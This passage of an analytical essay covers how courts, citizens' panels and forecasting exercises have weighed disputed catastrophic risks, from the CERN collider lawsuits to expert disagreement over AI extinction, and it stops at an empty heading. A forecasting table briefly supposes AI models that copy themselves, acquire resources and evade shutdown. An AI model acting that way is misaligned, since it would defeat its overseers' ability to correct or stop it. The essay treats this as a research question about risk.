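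The German courts came closer to ruling on the physics. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to use its vote at CERN to keep the collider's energy at a level that older machines had reached. She thought the planet had less than five years left in the worst case. The higher administrative court in Münster rejected her claim, and Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes an official statement that CERN's safety reports showed that a hazard was impossible. The court took this conclusion about physics from the organisation whose machine was in dispute.

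In February 2010 Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), also declined her case, because she had not substantiated the danger rather than because it lacked jurisdiction or she lacked standing. Some of her supporting ideas had never been published or worked out even in outline. The judges accepted that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before the state has to act, and that science must practically rule out an apocalyptic outcome. But they held that she could not meet her burden by demanding that the government disprove a warning. They reasoned that if courts accepted such warnings because the feared harm was enormous, anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a disaster to fit it.

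The German judges also said that courts cannot decide a scientific controversy. They checked whether the government had assessed the risk responsibly. In their summary of scientific opinion, most physicists who had studied the question considered the disaster scenarios refuted, while the minority claimed only that nobody had refuted them yet. No judge in any of these cases heard the opposing physicists question each other.

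### Judging the scientists instead of the physics

An American lawsuit could in principle have gone further. Johnson (2009), a law professor, argues in *The Black Hole Case* that a court in Illinois would have had jurisdiction over CERN because a laboratory there handled much of the collider's data. He also found a precedent for stopping an activity that is merely dangerous. In 1946 an appeals court ruled against a coal mine that might have sent a landslide onto a passing train, and wrote that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

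But Johnson thought that the usual methods for evaluating expert evidence would be useless to a judge who reached the merits. The judge could not check the calculations, and might have to hear a request for an emergency order ten days after the suit began. The *Daubert* questions about testing and acceptance by specialists would not help either. The only test that could confirm the critics' theory would destroy the Earth, and the specialists' acceptance proves little when the suit challenges their own conduct.

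Cost-benefit analysis also fails, because changing the guessed inputs can reverse the result. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had applied it to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an earlier machine on Long Island. He valued its research at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion, then multiplied a one-in-a-million chance of disaster over ten years by a loss of $500 trillion, for an expected loss of $500 million. This left the project with a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the guessed research benefit from $250 million a year to $350 million and cut the guessed value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, which turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion.

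He proposed that judges instead estimate how likely the experts are to be wrong, using evidence that a lay person can understand. He suggested asking whether the underlying theory is new and unstable, whether the work is prone to ordinary mistakes, whether the group discourages doubt, and whether its members have something to gain. A court could order CERN to hand over documents and could question its staff under oath.

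Johnson lists the arguments physicists gave that black holes were no danger. In 1999 they said that no foreseeable accelerator could make one, but in 2001 theorists said that the next accelerator might. In 2003 CERN relied on the argument that black holes would evaporate, and in 2004 William Unruh, a respected expert on black hole evaporation, questioned whether they would. In 2008 physicists made an argument based on white dwarfs, and five of the eight stars it used came from a single paper.

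There had also been ordinary mistakes. Four physicists who reviewed the Long Island machine calculated that, under one set of assumptions, the chance of catastrophe was at most one in 5,000, and they called this "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent objected, they recalculated the bound as one in 50,000 and withdrew their opinion on what was acceptable. This is Johnson's best example, because a judge with no training in physics could have seen that a one in 5,000 chance of destroying the Earth is alarming.

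His evidence on motive is also strong. CERN had told the US government that the collider was of "overriding priority" for its future. The five people who wrote its safety report all gave CERN as their address, and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the paper the report relied on. Kantrowitz's rule that judges should not also be advocates would have prohibited this arrangement.

Johnson takes the sequence of abandoned arguments as a sign that the theory was too unsettled to trust. But physicists may also have answered each criticism with a better argument, and the last one depends less on untested theory because it is based on stars that exist. The 2008 paper still argued that evaporation was to be expected, and added the argument about stars in case that was wrong.

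Johnson's other signs of trouble are common. Most large experiments involve a close-knit group whose careers depend on the work, so a judge who relied on these signs alone could stop nearly any large experiment. Unlike the habits of the laboratory workers in Cambridge, the physicists' habits affected only how far anyone should trust their assurances, not the danger itself. Johnson took no position on whether a court should have stopped the collider.

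### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues, three philosophers at Oxford, put a similar worry into mathematics. When a report says that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, it gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. To get the chance that a decision-maker needs, one has to add what might happen if the argument is flawed. If X is the disaster and A is the argument being sound, then:

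P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the report's estimate of the chance of disaster is one in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the expected number of deaths rises from about 6.5 to about 6,500.

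Correcting for possible errors in a safety argument matters most when the stated risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, speaking at a conference in Oxford, put the probability of a black-hole disaster below one in 10⁴⁰. Almost any probability assigned to an error in the argument would be larger than that.

Ord and colleagues invented the last two figures, which they describe as illustrative. Their estimate of the chance of a flaw has some support, because a statistical study of biomedical journals suggested that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received close scrutiny. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

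The estimated chance of disaster given a flaw has almost no support, yet the total depends directly on it. If that chance is one in ten instead of one in a thousand, the total becomes one in 10,000. If it is one in a billion, the total is about one in a billion. Johnson found the same weakness in Posner's calculation.

An argument can also be flawed and still have a true conclusion. The safety case for the Long Island collider relied partly on the Earth having survived so far. Five years after the machine started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived. Ord and colleagues use this as proof that experts miss serious flaws. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the error, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

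Still, the formula is useful without exact figures, because anyone who wants to keep the one-in-a-billion estimate has to explain why the second term is just as small. One way is to give several independent arguments. The white-dwarf paper offered three: that black holes should evaporate, that surviving ones should keep an electric charge and so be easily stopped, and that the dense stars still exist. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the failures may well be related, since the same two physicists made all three arguments. Checks by independent teams would give better assurance.

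### Where AI risk differs

As in the collider cases, the event people fear from AI has never happened, many of the people who understand the technology best earn their living from it, and nobody would want to confirm the danger by experiment. An American court would also have the same doubts about a speculative injury that threatens everyone.

The greatest difference is that collider physicists largely agreed about the risk, whereas AI researchers are split over whether the risk from AI is negligible or very large. Johnson's method was a way to question a consensus, so it is much less useful where there is none. A judge could look for self-interest among AI developers, but would find that some of their own employees are giving the warnings.

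The flawed-argument formula also gives different results for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on expert estimates even when they are imprecise and contested, and describes the claimed chances of an AI disaster as "very far from tiny". When the estimate is large, doubt about the argument can pull the total down. If an argument puts the risk at 10% but has an even chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is, the total is 5.5%. But a sceptic who claims a risk of one in a million has the physicists' problem in a worse form. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the sceptic is wrong, and the risk in that case is 5%, the total is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the original claim. These figures are as invented as those of Ord and colleagues, but the chance of a flaw is surely higher for an argument about future AI than for one about proton collisions.

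AI risk claims also lack an equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence. Physicists could cite billions of years of natural collisions more violent than those in a collider, but there is no known case of a world that built machines more capable than people and survived. On the other hand, the outcome with AI depends partly on what developers do, whereas the outcome of a collision depends on the laws of physics, which a court cannot change. A court could try to make an AI system safer by ordering a company to test it or restrict access to it.

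An AI claim might therefore do better under the German ruling than the collider claim did. The constitutional court said that the state has to take precautions against a catastrophe that scientists seriously discuss or that specialists cannot fully rule out. The woman from Zurich could not show that the collider posed such a risk. Someone worried about AI could cite many published researchers who think a catastrophe is possible, but would still need a plausible account of how a particular system could cause one. Even then, the judges would probably consider only whether the government had assessed the risk properly, without resolving the experts' disagreement.

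## Citizens' panels that have questioned experts on AI

The judges in the collider cases could decide them without ruling on the physics, but the organisers of a citizens' panel can ask it any question, including how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Since 2019, organisers in several countries have brought together groups of ordinary residents to hear AI experts for days at a time. They have asked these groups about the uses and regulation of AI, and none of the panels described below had to judge whether a catastrophe is likely.

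### The citizens' jury and the consensus conference

Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, devised the citizens' jury in the early 1970s and founded the Jefferson Center in Minneapolis to run it. In his format, the organisers write the question the jury has to answer, called the charge. They survey a random sample of residents, ask who would serve, and choose 12 to 24 people who together resemble the population in age, sex, education and often opinion on the subject. The organisers pay the jurors, who usually sit for four or five days.

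The organisers choose the witnesses, normally with advice from a committee that includes people on different sides of the issue. Each witness speaks and then takes questions from the jurors. Some organisers have opposed witnesses appear together and answer each other. The jurors then discuss the question with a moderator, vote, and write their recommendations with some help from staff. Before they leave, they say whether they thought the staff had favoured a side.

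The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, developed the consensus conference in the 1980s. It adapted an American medical format, in which a panel of doctors and researchers hears specialists on a treatment, by using a panel of lay people instead. The Board advertised for volunteers and picked about 14 of them. They spent two weekends preparing, read a briefing paper and wrote the questions for the conference. The organisers then settled the list of experts, and the panel could ask for others.

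At the public conference, which lasted three or four days, the experts answered the panel's questions in short talks and then took more questions. The panel wrote its conclusions alone, aiming for a text that every member could accept. On the last day the experts could correct factual mistakes in the text but could not change its opinions. This step takes little effort, and an expert who read the aspartame board's draft could have corrected its hamburger figure in a minute.

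Neither citizens' juries nor consensus conferences have an opposing expert question witnesses, as Kantrowitz's case managers would. Lay members can ask witnesses how they know something, but it usually takes someone in the field to ask about an experiment the witness left out. A citizens' jury charged with judging the chance of catastrophe would have to answer that question, while the members of a consensus conference on AI set their own questions and could choose to discuss AI in schools instead.

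Most newer panels, often called citizens' assemblies, combine parts of both. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), organisers usually invite a random sample of the population and then choose members by lottery from those who accept.

### What organisers have asked about AI

The earliest AI panels, which also had the most precise task, were two citizens' juries that researchers in Manchester ran in 2019 with Britain's data protection regulator. Each jury had 18 people and met for five days. The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems, and the more accurate a system was, the less it could explain its decisions. They chose one system for each of four jobs, which were diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and deciding which offenders should get rehabilitation. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that the jurors preferred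 accuracy in the two medical cases but valued explanation at least as much in the other two. The researchers noted that people in the field often assume patients care more about explanations than these jurors did.

Jurors could answer this because the organisers had specified how accurate each imaginary system was. Accuracy was therefore not in dispute, and the jury only had to say which combination of accuracy and explanation it wanted.

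Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, organised the October 2023 US Public Assembly on High Risk AI with the Center for New Democratic Processes, the current name of Crosby's Jefferson Center. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) argues for public involvement on the grounds that OpenAI's rehiring of Sam Altman after its board removed him showed that a few executives make decisions affecting billions of people. Forty randomly selected residents met online over eight days and heard from experts. According to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University, they considered AI in administration, health care, search and face recognition, and discussed how to assess the risks and who should be responsible for harm. "High risk" in the assembly's name therefore meant uses that could seriously harm individuals,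 as regulators tend to use the phrase.

A few weeks later, Britain held an international AI Safety Summit on the dangers of the most advanced systems. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, ran a People's Panel on AI alongside it, with eleven members from across England. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes a day on which the members attended talks about AI and work, questioned an expert panel, and watched a recording of the summit's closing session, where working groups reported their conclusions. The recording was probably the closest they came to hearing testimony on catastrophic risk, and they could not question the speakers. Their first recommendation, in Davies (2023), *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, was a global governing body for AI that would involve citizens.

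The Belgian government had 60 randomly selected people discuss AI over three weekends in early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. It asked them to set out what citizens expect of European AI policy.

Several later panels have focused on particular uses of AI. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents that considered whether an AI system should distribute electricity during shortages. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), drew on public deliberative sessions about AI in health care. A European Union panel of about 150 people made 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, and The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* lists AI among the panel's many topics.

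Deliberative polls use the same idea with more people. The organisers survey a random sample of people, who then read briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. Afterwards the organisers survey them again. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law about algorithms that make decisions on matters such as jobs, health care and housing. Another Stanford project came closer to advanced AI because it concerned agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026), 503 people in the United States and India took part, and Meta, Microsoft and four other companies listened to their views on high-stakes decisions and privacy.

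### The Swiss assembly of 2025

The fullest public record of a recent panel is the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland for the invitations. Of the people invited, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those (about 2.5% of the addresses) offered to attend for four days.

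The volunteers differed somewhat from respondents as a whole. Of the volunteers, 49.2% had a university-level education, compared with 44.0% of all respondents, and only 6.8% placed themselves on the right of the political scale, compared with 11.2%. The organisers corrected for some of this with a weighted lottery that gave people from underrepresented groups a better chance of selection. Among the 40 who took part, 37.5% had a university-level education and 8.1% were on the right. The lottery could not correct for the willingness of all 40 to spend two weekends on AI.

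Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in such panels, ran the process. On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained the history of AI, how it works, its data and energy needs, and Swiss projects in the field. Two members of the Swiss parliament then discussed regulation and national control over technology. Salathé spoke again on the second morning, along with Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++, and the panel members asked questions. The panel members then worked in groups and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. They narrowed these to five issues on the third day and spent the fourth writing proposals and voting on them. Most of the four days went on discussion and drafting, with perhaps a day of testimony, compared with the 75 hours the Cambridge board heard.

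The members wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a task force on cybercrime. They also wrote that AI is a "good servant, bad master" and called for limits on its power to make decisions on its own.

In the questionnaire before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses. When people picked priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI drew 21.3% of the choices, almost as many as ethics and transparency, which came second. Yet the assembly's five issues included job losses but not uncontrollable AI.

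The testimony may be part of the reason, since EPFL's list of topics for the talks includes neither extinction nor loss of control. The members may also have preferred problems that Switzerland could do something about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people resist messages about extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. If they are right, a panel that sets its own agenda will tend to avoid catastrophic risks even when its members worry about them, so an organiser who wants an answer about those risks has to include the question in the panel's charge.

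### How far people changed their minds

At the end, 39 of the 40 Swiss members filled in another questionnaire. On average they reported a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change. There was no comparison group, so part of the shift could have come from something else, such as news during the two weeks between the weekends.

Stanford's October 2025 poll was better designed to measure changes in opinion because it compared its 202 American participants with a control group of 273 people, and the 52 from Colorado with one of 67. If support for a rule rose by ten points among the participants and eight among the controls, only about two points would be due to the deliberation.

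The only before-and-after figures on catastrophe itself come from a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, a much weaker exercise than a panel. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience questioned him for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which was a move of one band on a seven-band scale. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

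People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. Field's respondents also barely changed their views after reading a short text. People who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again, so a lay panel is likely to change its views much more than the experts who testify to it.

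*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote themselves, treats the rise in people's confidence as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not he is right. The respondents had come to a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to agree with it afterwards.

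In both cases the audience moved towards the main speaker's view. Swiss residents came to like AI more after an introduction from an AI professor, and Americans became more afraid of it after hearing Soares. These are different populations answering different questions, so I would not put much weight on the comparison without other evidence that the information stage matters.

The political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer surveyed a citizens' jury several times as it considered the future of a road through the rainforest in Queensland, Australia. In 2003 they reported that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion afterwards. One jury of a dozen people is weak evidence, but it suggests that whoever picks the briefing papers and witnesses has more influence than whoever moderates the discussion.

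### Organisers and deference

Critics say that citizens' panels reproduce the organiser's agenda. In 2007, for example, the British government hired the firm Opinion Leader Research to run public deliberations on building new nuclear power stations. Greenpeace complained about the briefing material, and in 2008 the market research industry's standards body ruled that some of it was misleading or unbalanced enough to risk steering the participants.

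Critics could also cite the Swiss assembly as evidence that organisers steer panels. Its members asked for lasting public funding for AI research, and their examples included EPFL, the organiser, and Apertus, a Swiss AI model that EPFL helped to build. But the members may already have trusted universities, since 57% of the questionnaire's respondents did, while 10% trusted technology companies. A university AI centre is also unlikely to have steered them towards a tax on AI providers or a warning against an "all-AI" world.

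*Building Trust* (Crockett, Latham and colleagues, 2023) presents the People's Panel for AI in Greater Manchester as a way to build public trust in AI products. The questioning seems to have been serious. According to Manchester Metropolitan University, nine residents trained for two days and then, over four sessions, questioned businesses and researchers who pitched their products. But a panel would fail at the stated aim if its members came away trusting the products less, even for good reasons.

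Practitioners reply that Crosby's advisory committees let opponents object to a witness list before the jury sees it, and that the Danish panels could ask for experts the organisers had left out. Organisers also ask members about bias. The Swiss members rated EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality and the facilitators 10.1. These scores are reassuring about how the staff behaved, but they are weak evidence that the choice of witnesses was balanced, because a member who has never heard the case for catastrophic risk cannot notice that it is missing.

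A better check would be to run two panels with the same charge and let opposing sides each choose the witnesses for one of them. If both panels reached similar conclusions, the choice of witnesses would matter less than critics fear. The 2019 British juries used the same design for both groups of residents, so they tested whether the second group would agree with the first.

The other common criticism is that lay people defer to experts. The 2019 jurors did not, at least on how much explanation patients need, but that question was about what people want, so they had no reason to defer to computer scientists. Jurors would have good reason to defer to someone on the probability that an AI system escapes human control, but the experts disagree about who that should be.

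*From Clicks to Consensus* notes that citizens' panels typically reach high agreement, and members of the Swiss panel rated their final report 10.4 out of 11. But people who think extinction is likely and people who think it is absurd can both vote for more research funding. A jury voting on a specific charge would expose that disagreement, while a panel looking for wording everyone can accept may hide it.

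### Proposals for an assembly on frontier AI

Some people now want a citizens' assembly on the most advanced AI systems. Project Save the World, a Canadian peace group, held an "AI Risk Inquiry" over five weeks from October 2025. The participants were members who had signed up and promised to study beforehand. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) calls for a global assembly chosen by lot, whose members would serve no more than two or three years. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a similar recommendation for a standing national assembly.

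Kevin Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) proposes a panel with more direct power. In it, 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave, and companies would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. The members would first be briefed for three months, far longer than any panel on AI has been, with material compiled by experts from government and industry. But critics of the companies would have no guaranteed part in writing that material, whereas Crosby's committees were meant to guarantee them one.

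The most ambitious proposal is about the speed of AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, compares the race between companies and between countries to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only if he expects the others to desert. On this view, AI developers would rather slow down together than race, but they lack assurance that their rivals will slow down too. Independent evaluators could check what each company is doing, but the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to act as a witness that all sides can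 believe.

Comparing the AI race to a stag hunt works only if each side thinks that racing might ruin it. A company that puts the chance of disaster at one in a million may prefer winning to a shared slowdown, and then assurances that its rivals will slow down won't make it cooperate. Whether the race is a stag hunt therefore depends partly on the disputed probability of disaster, which the assembly would have to take from experts.

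*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* proposes that an assembly say what society values and how much risk it will bear, without having to diagnose technical problems. The French climate convention of 2019–2020 worked roughly this way. The government set a target of cutting emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, and asked the convention's 150 members how to reach it fairly, not whether the climate was warming.

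An assembly on AI has no such settled fact to start from, but its members could answer conditionally. They might, for instance, accept a one in 100,000 chance of losing control of AI in exchange for better medicine, but want development to stop if the chance were one in 100. Officials would then know what the public wants at either level of risk, but would still need someone to tell them what the actual risk is.

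## How opposed AI risk experts have been brought together

Officials who want to know how large the risk is have to ask experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Since 2022, several organisers have tried to get these experts to respond to each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how people make predictions, has gone furthest, paying participants for weeks of work and asking them to understand the other side as well as argue with it.

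### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 89 experts on particular dangers, such as AI or nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events a year or two away. They made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

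The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. An argument was supposed to earn credit only if it moved people towards the truth, whereas a lawyer gains by persuading a jury of anything that helps the client. But this incentive was weakest on the most important questions, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 until then.

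The median AI expert's final estimate was a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every cause of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI than for nuclear weapons or disease, and months of discussion had done little to narrow it.

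In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Others suspected that the experts talked mostly to people who agreed with them. If either explanation is right, more time and better conversation should bring the two sides together. The institute tested this in its next project.

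### Eight weeks on one question

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe an adversarial collaboration they ran in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

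Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Moderators ran about 35 one-hour video calls, each between one sceptic and one concerned participant. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for the cruxes of their disagreement.

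Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring, not because of their opponents' arguments.

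The strict definition explains only part of the gap. The median estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years were 32% and 1%.

In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side gave for its own view. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem. But the concerned participants left out the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become that dangerous, and the sceptics left out the concerned participants' argument that survival also requires many things to go right. The second omission matters because the sceptics' favourite argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Which outcome seems to require more steps depends on what someone expects to happen by default, and the two sides disagreed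 about that.

### What would change their minds

The two groups and the researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, events that people could check by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour. For each event, participants estimated the chance that it would happen and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen. For example, someone who puts catastrophe at 20%, gives an event a 35% chance, and would go to 28% if it happened must go to 15.7% if it does not, because the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average 20%.

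The table shows group medians for five of the events. It includes alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
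| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |

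The first event, a finding by METR or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, was the best crux, meaning that its outcome should reduce the disagreement most. The median pair by this measure were a sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, and a concerned participant, whom they call Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the testers did reach that finding, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If they did not, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, and the researchers used a compromise of about 22%. On average, the pair would end up a little over 21 points apart, so learning the answer to even the best crux would close only about one point of the gap, or 5%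 of it.

So the crux would narrow the disagreement mainly if years passed without the feared abilities, which would reassure the concerned group. Finding those abilities would often leave the two sides further apart. Some in the concerned group thought such a finding would show that danger was closer, while others thought it would be reassuring that testers were good enough to catch the abilities.

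Arithmetic also limits how far any crux can be expected to move a confident sceptic. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already averages to 0.1%. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold if testers found a model with those abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

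Each group's estimates would shift most if people it already trusted changed their minds. The sceptics would become about ten times more worried if superforecasters did. If leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, the sceptics would not move at all, while the concerned would drop from 25% to 6%, which made this the event most likely to drive the groups apart. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants were mostly treating a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, which is reasonable. But it makes a science court less likely to convert the experts, since the judges would come from neither camp.

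Six of the 33 quick questions were useless as cruxes because their answers would not have changed the median person's view on either side. They included some that people often argue about, such as whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

### Where the disagreement lay

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Much of their disagreement about what AI would do by 2100 was about how quickly its effects would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one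 very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%.

The researchers also trace the gap to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts began from the history of species, in which the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. The concerned experts were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous system first. This fits the finding by Koçak and colleagues that causal claims and forecasts divide the two camps more than values do. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

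A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggested that the concerned side might favour long arguments because of what it has to prove, not because of temperament. Nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, so a sceptic can point to the record, while anyone predicting a catastrophe has to explain how it would happen. Another commenter replied that this does not help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. Both points seem right. A judge should want more evidence for a long argument, but the absence of past catastrophes is weak evidence about a technology that nobody has built before.

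The study was small. Most of the sceptics were generalists, while all of the concerned group worked on AI or related research, so it is unclear whether belief or profession explains how they argued. The typical sceptic was not an AI researcher who dismisses the danger, such as Yann LeCun. The quick forecasts were also rough. When the researchers asked almost the same question about METR twice, the concerned group's median probability was 40% after ten minutes' thought and 25% after an hour's.

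Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change more minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together and could examine the results, whereas the AI forecasters could examine only each other's reasoning before 2030. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the AI project as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about exploring the "limits" of adversarial collaboration.

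### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores that language models later reached on three tests. For a set of competition mathematics problems, the experts had said 21.4% and the superforecasters 9.3%. The probabilities were 25% and 7.2% for multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, and 43.5% and 20.1% for questions about long texts. AI systems reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical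 Olympiad in 2025, which the experts had expected in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

An official who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 should have since shifted some trust towards the experts, because each of the three test results was between two and three and a half times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the three ratios gives a factor of about 17, but that overstates the evidence for the experts, because all three results reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models.

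It is also unclear how much the shift should affect estimates of extinction risk. Someone can underestimate how fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that killing everyone is hard. The surprise is most directly relevant to timing, and so to the sceptics' date of 2450. Most of the collaboration's cruxes resolve by 2030, and the institute leaves open how much weight a good record on them should give a forecast for 2100.

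### Debates in front of an audience

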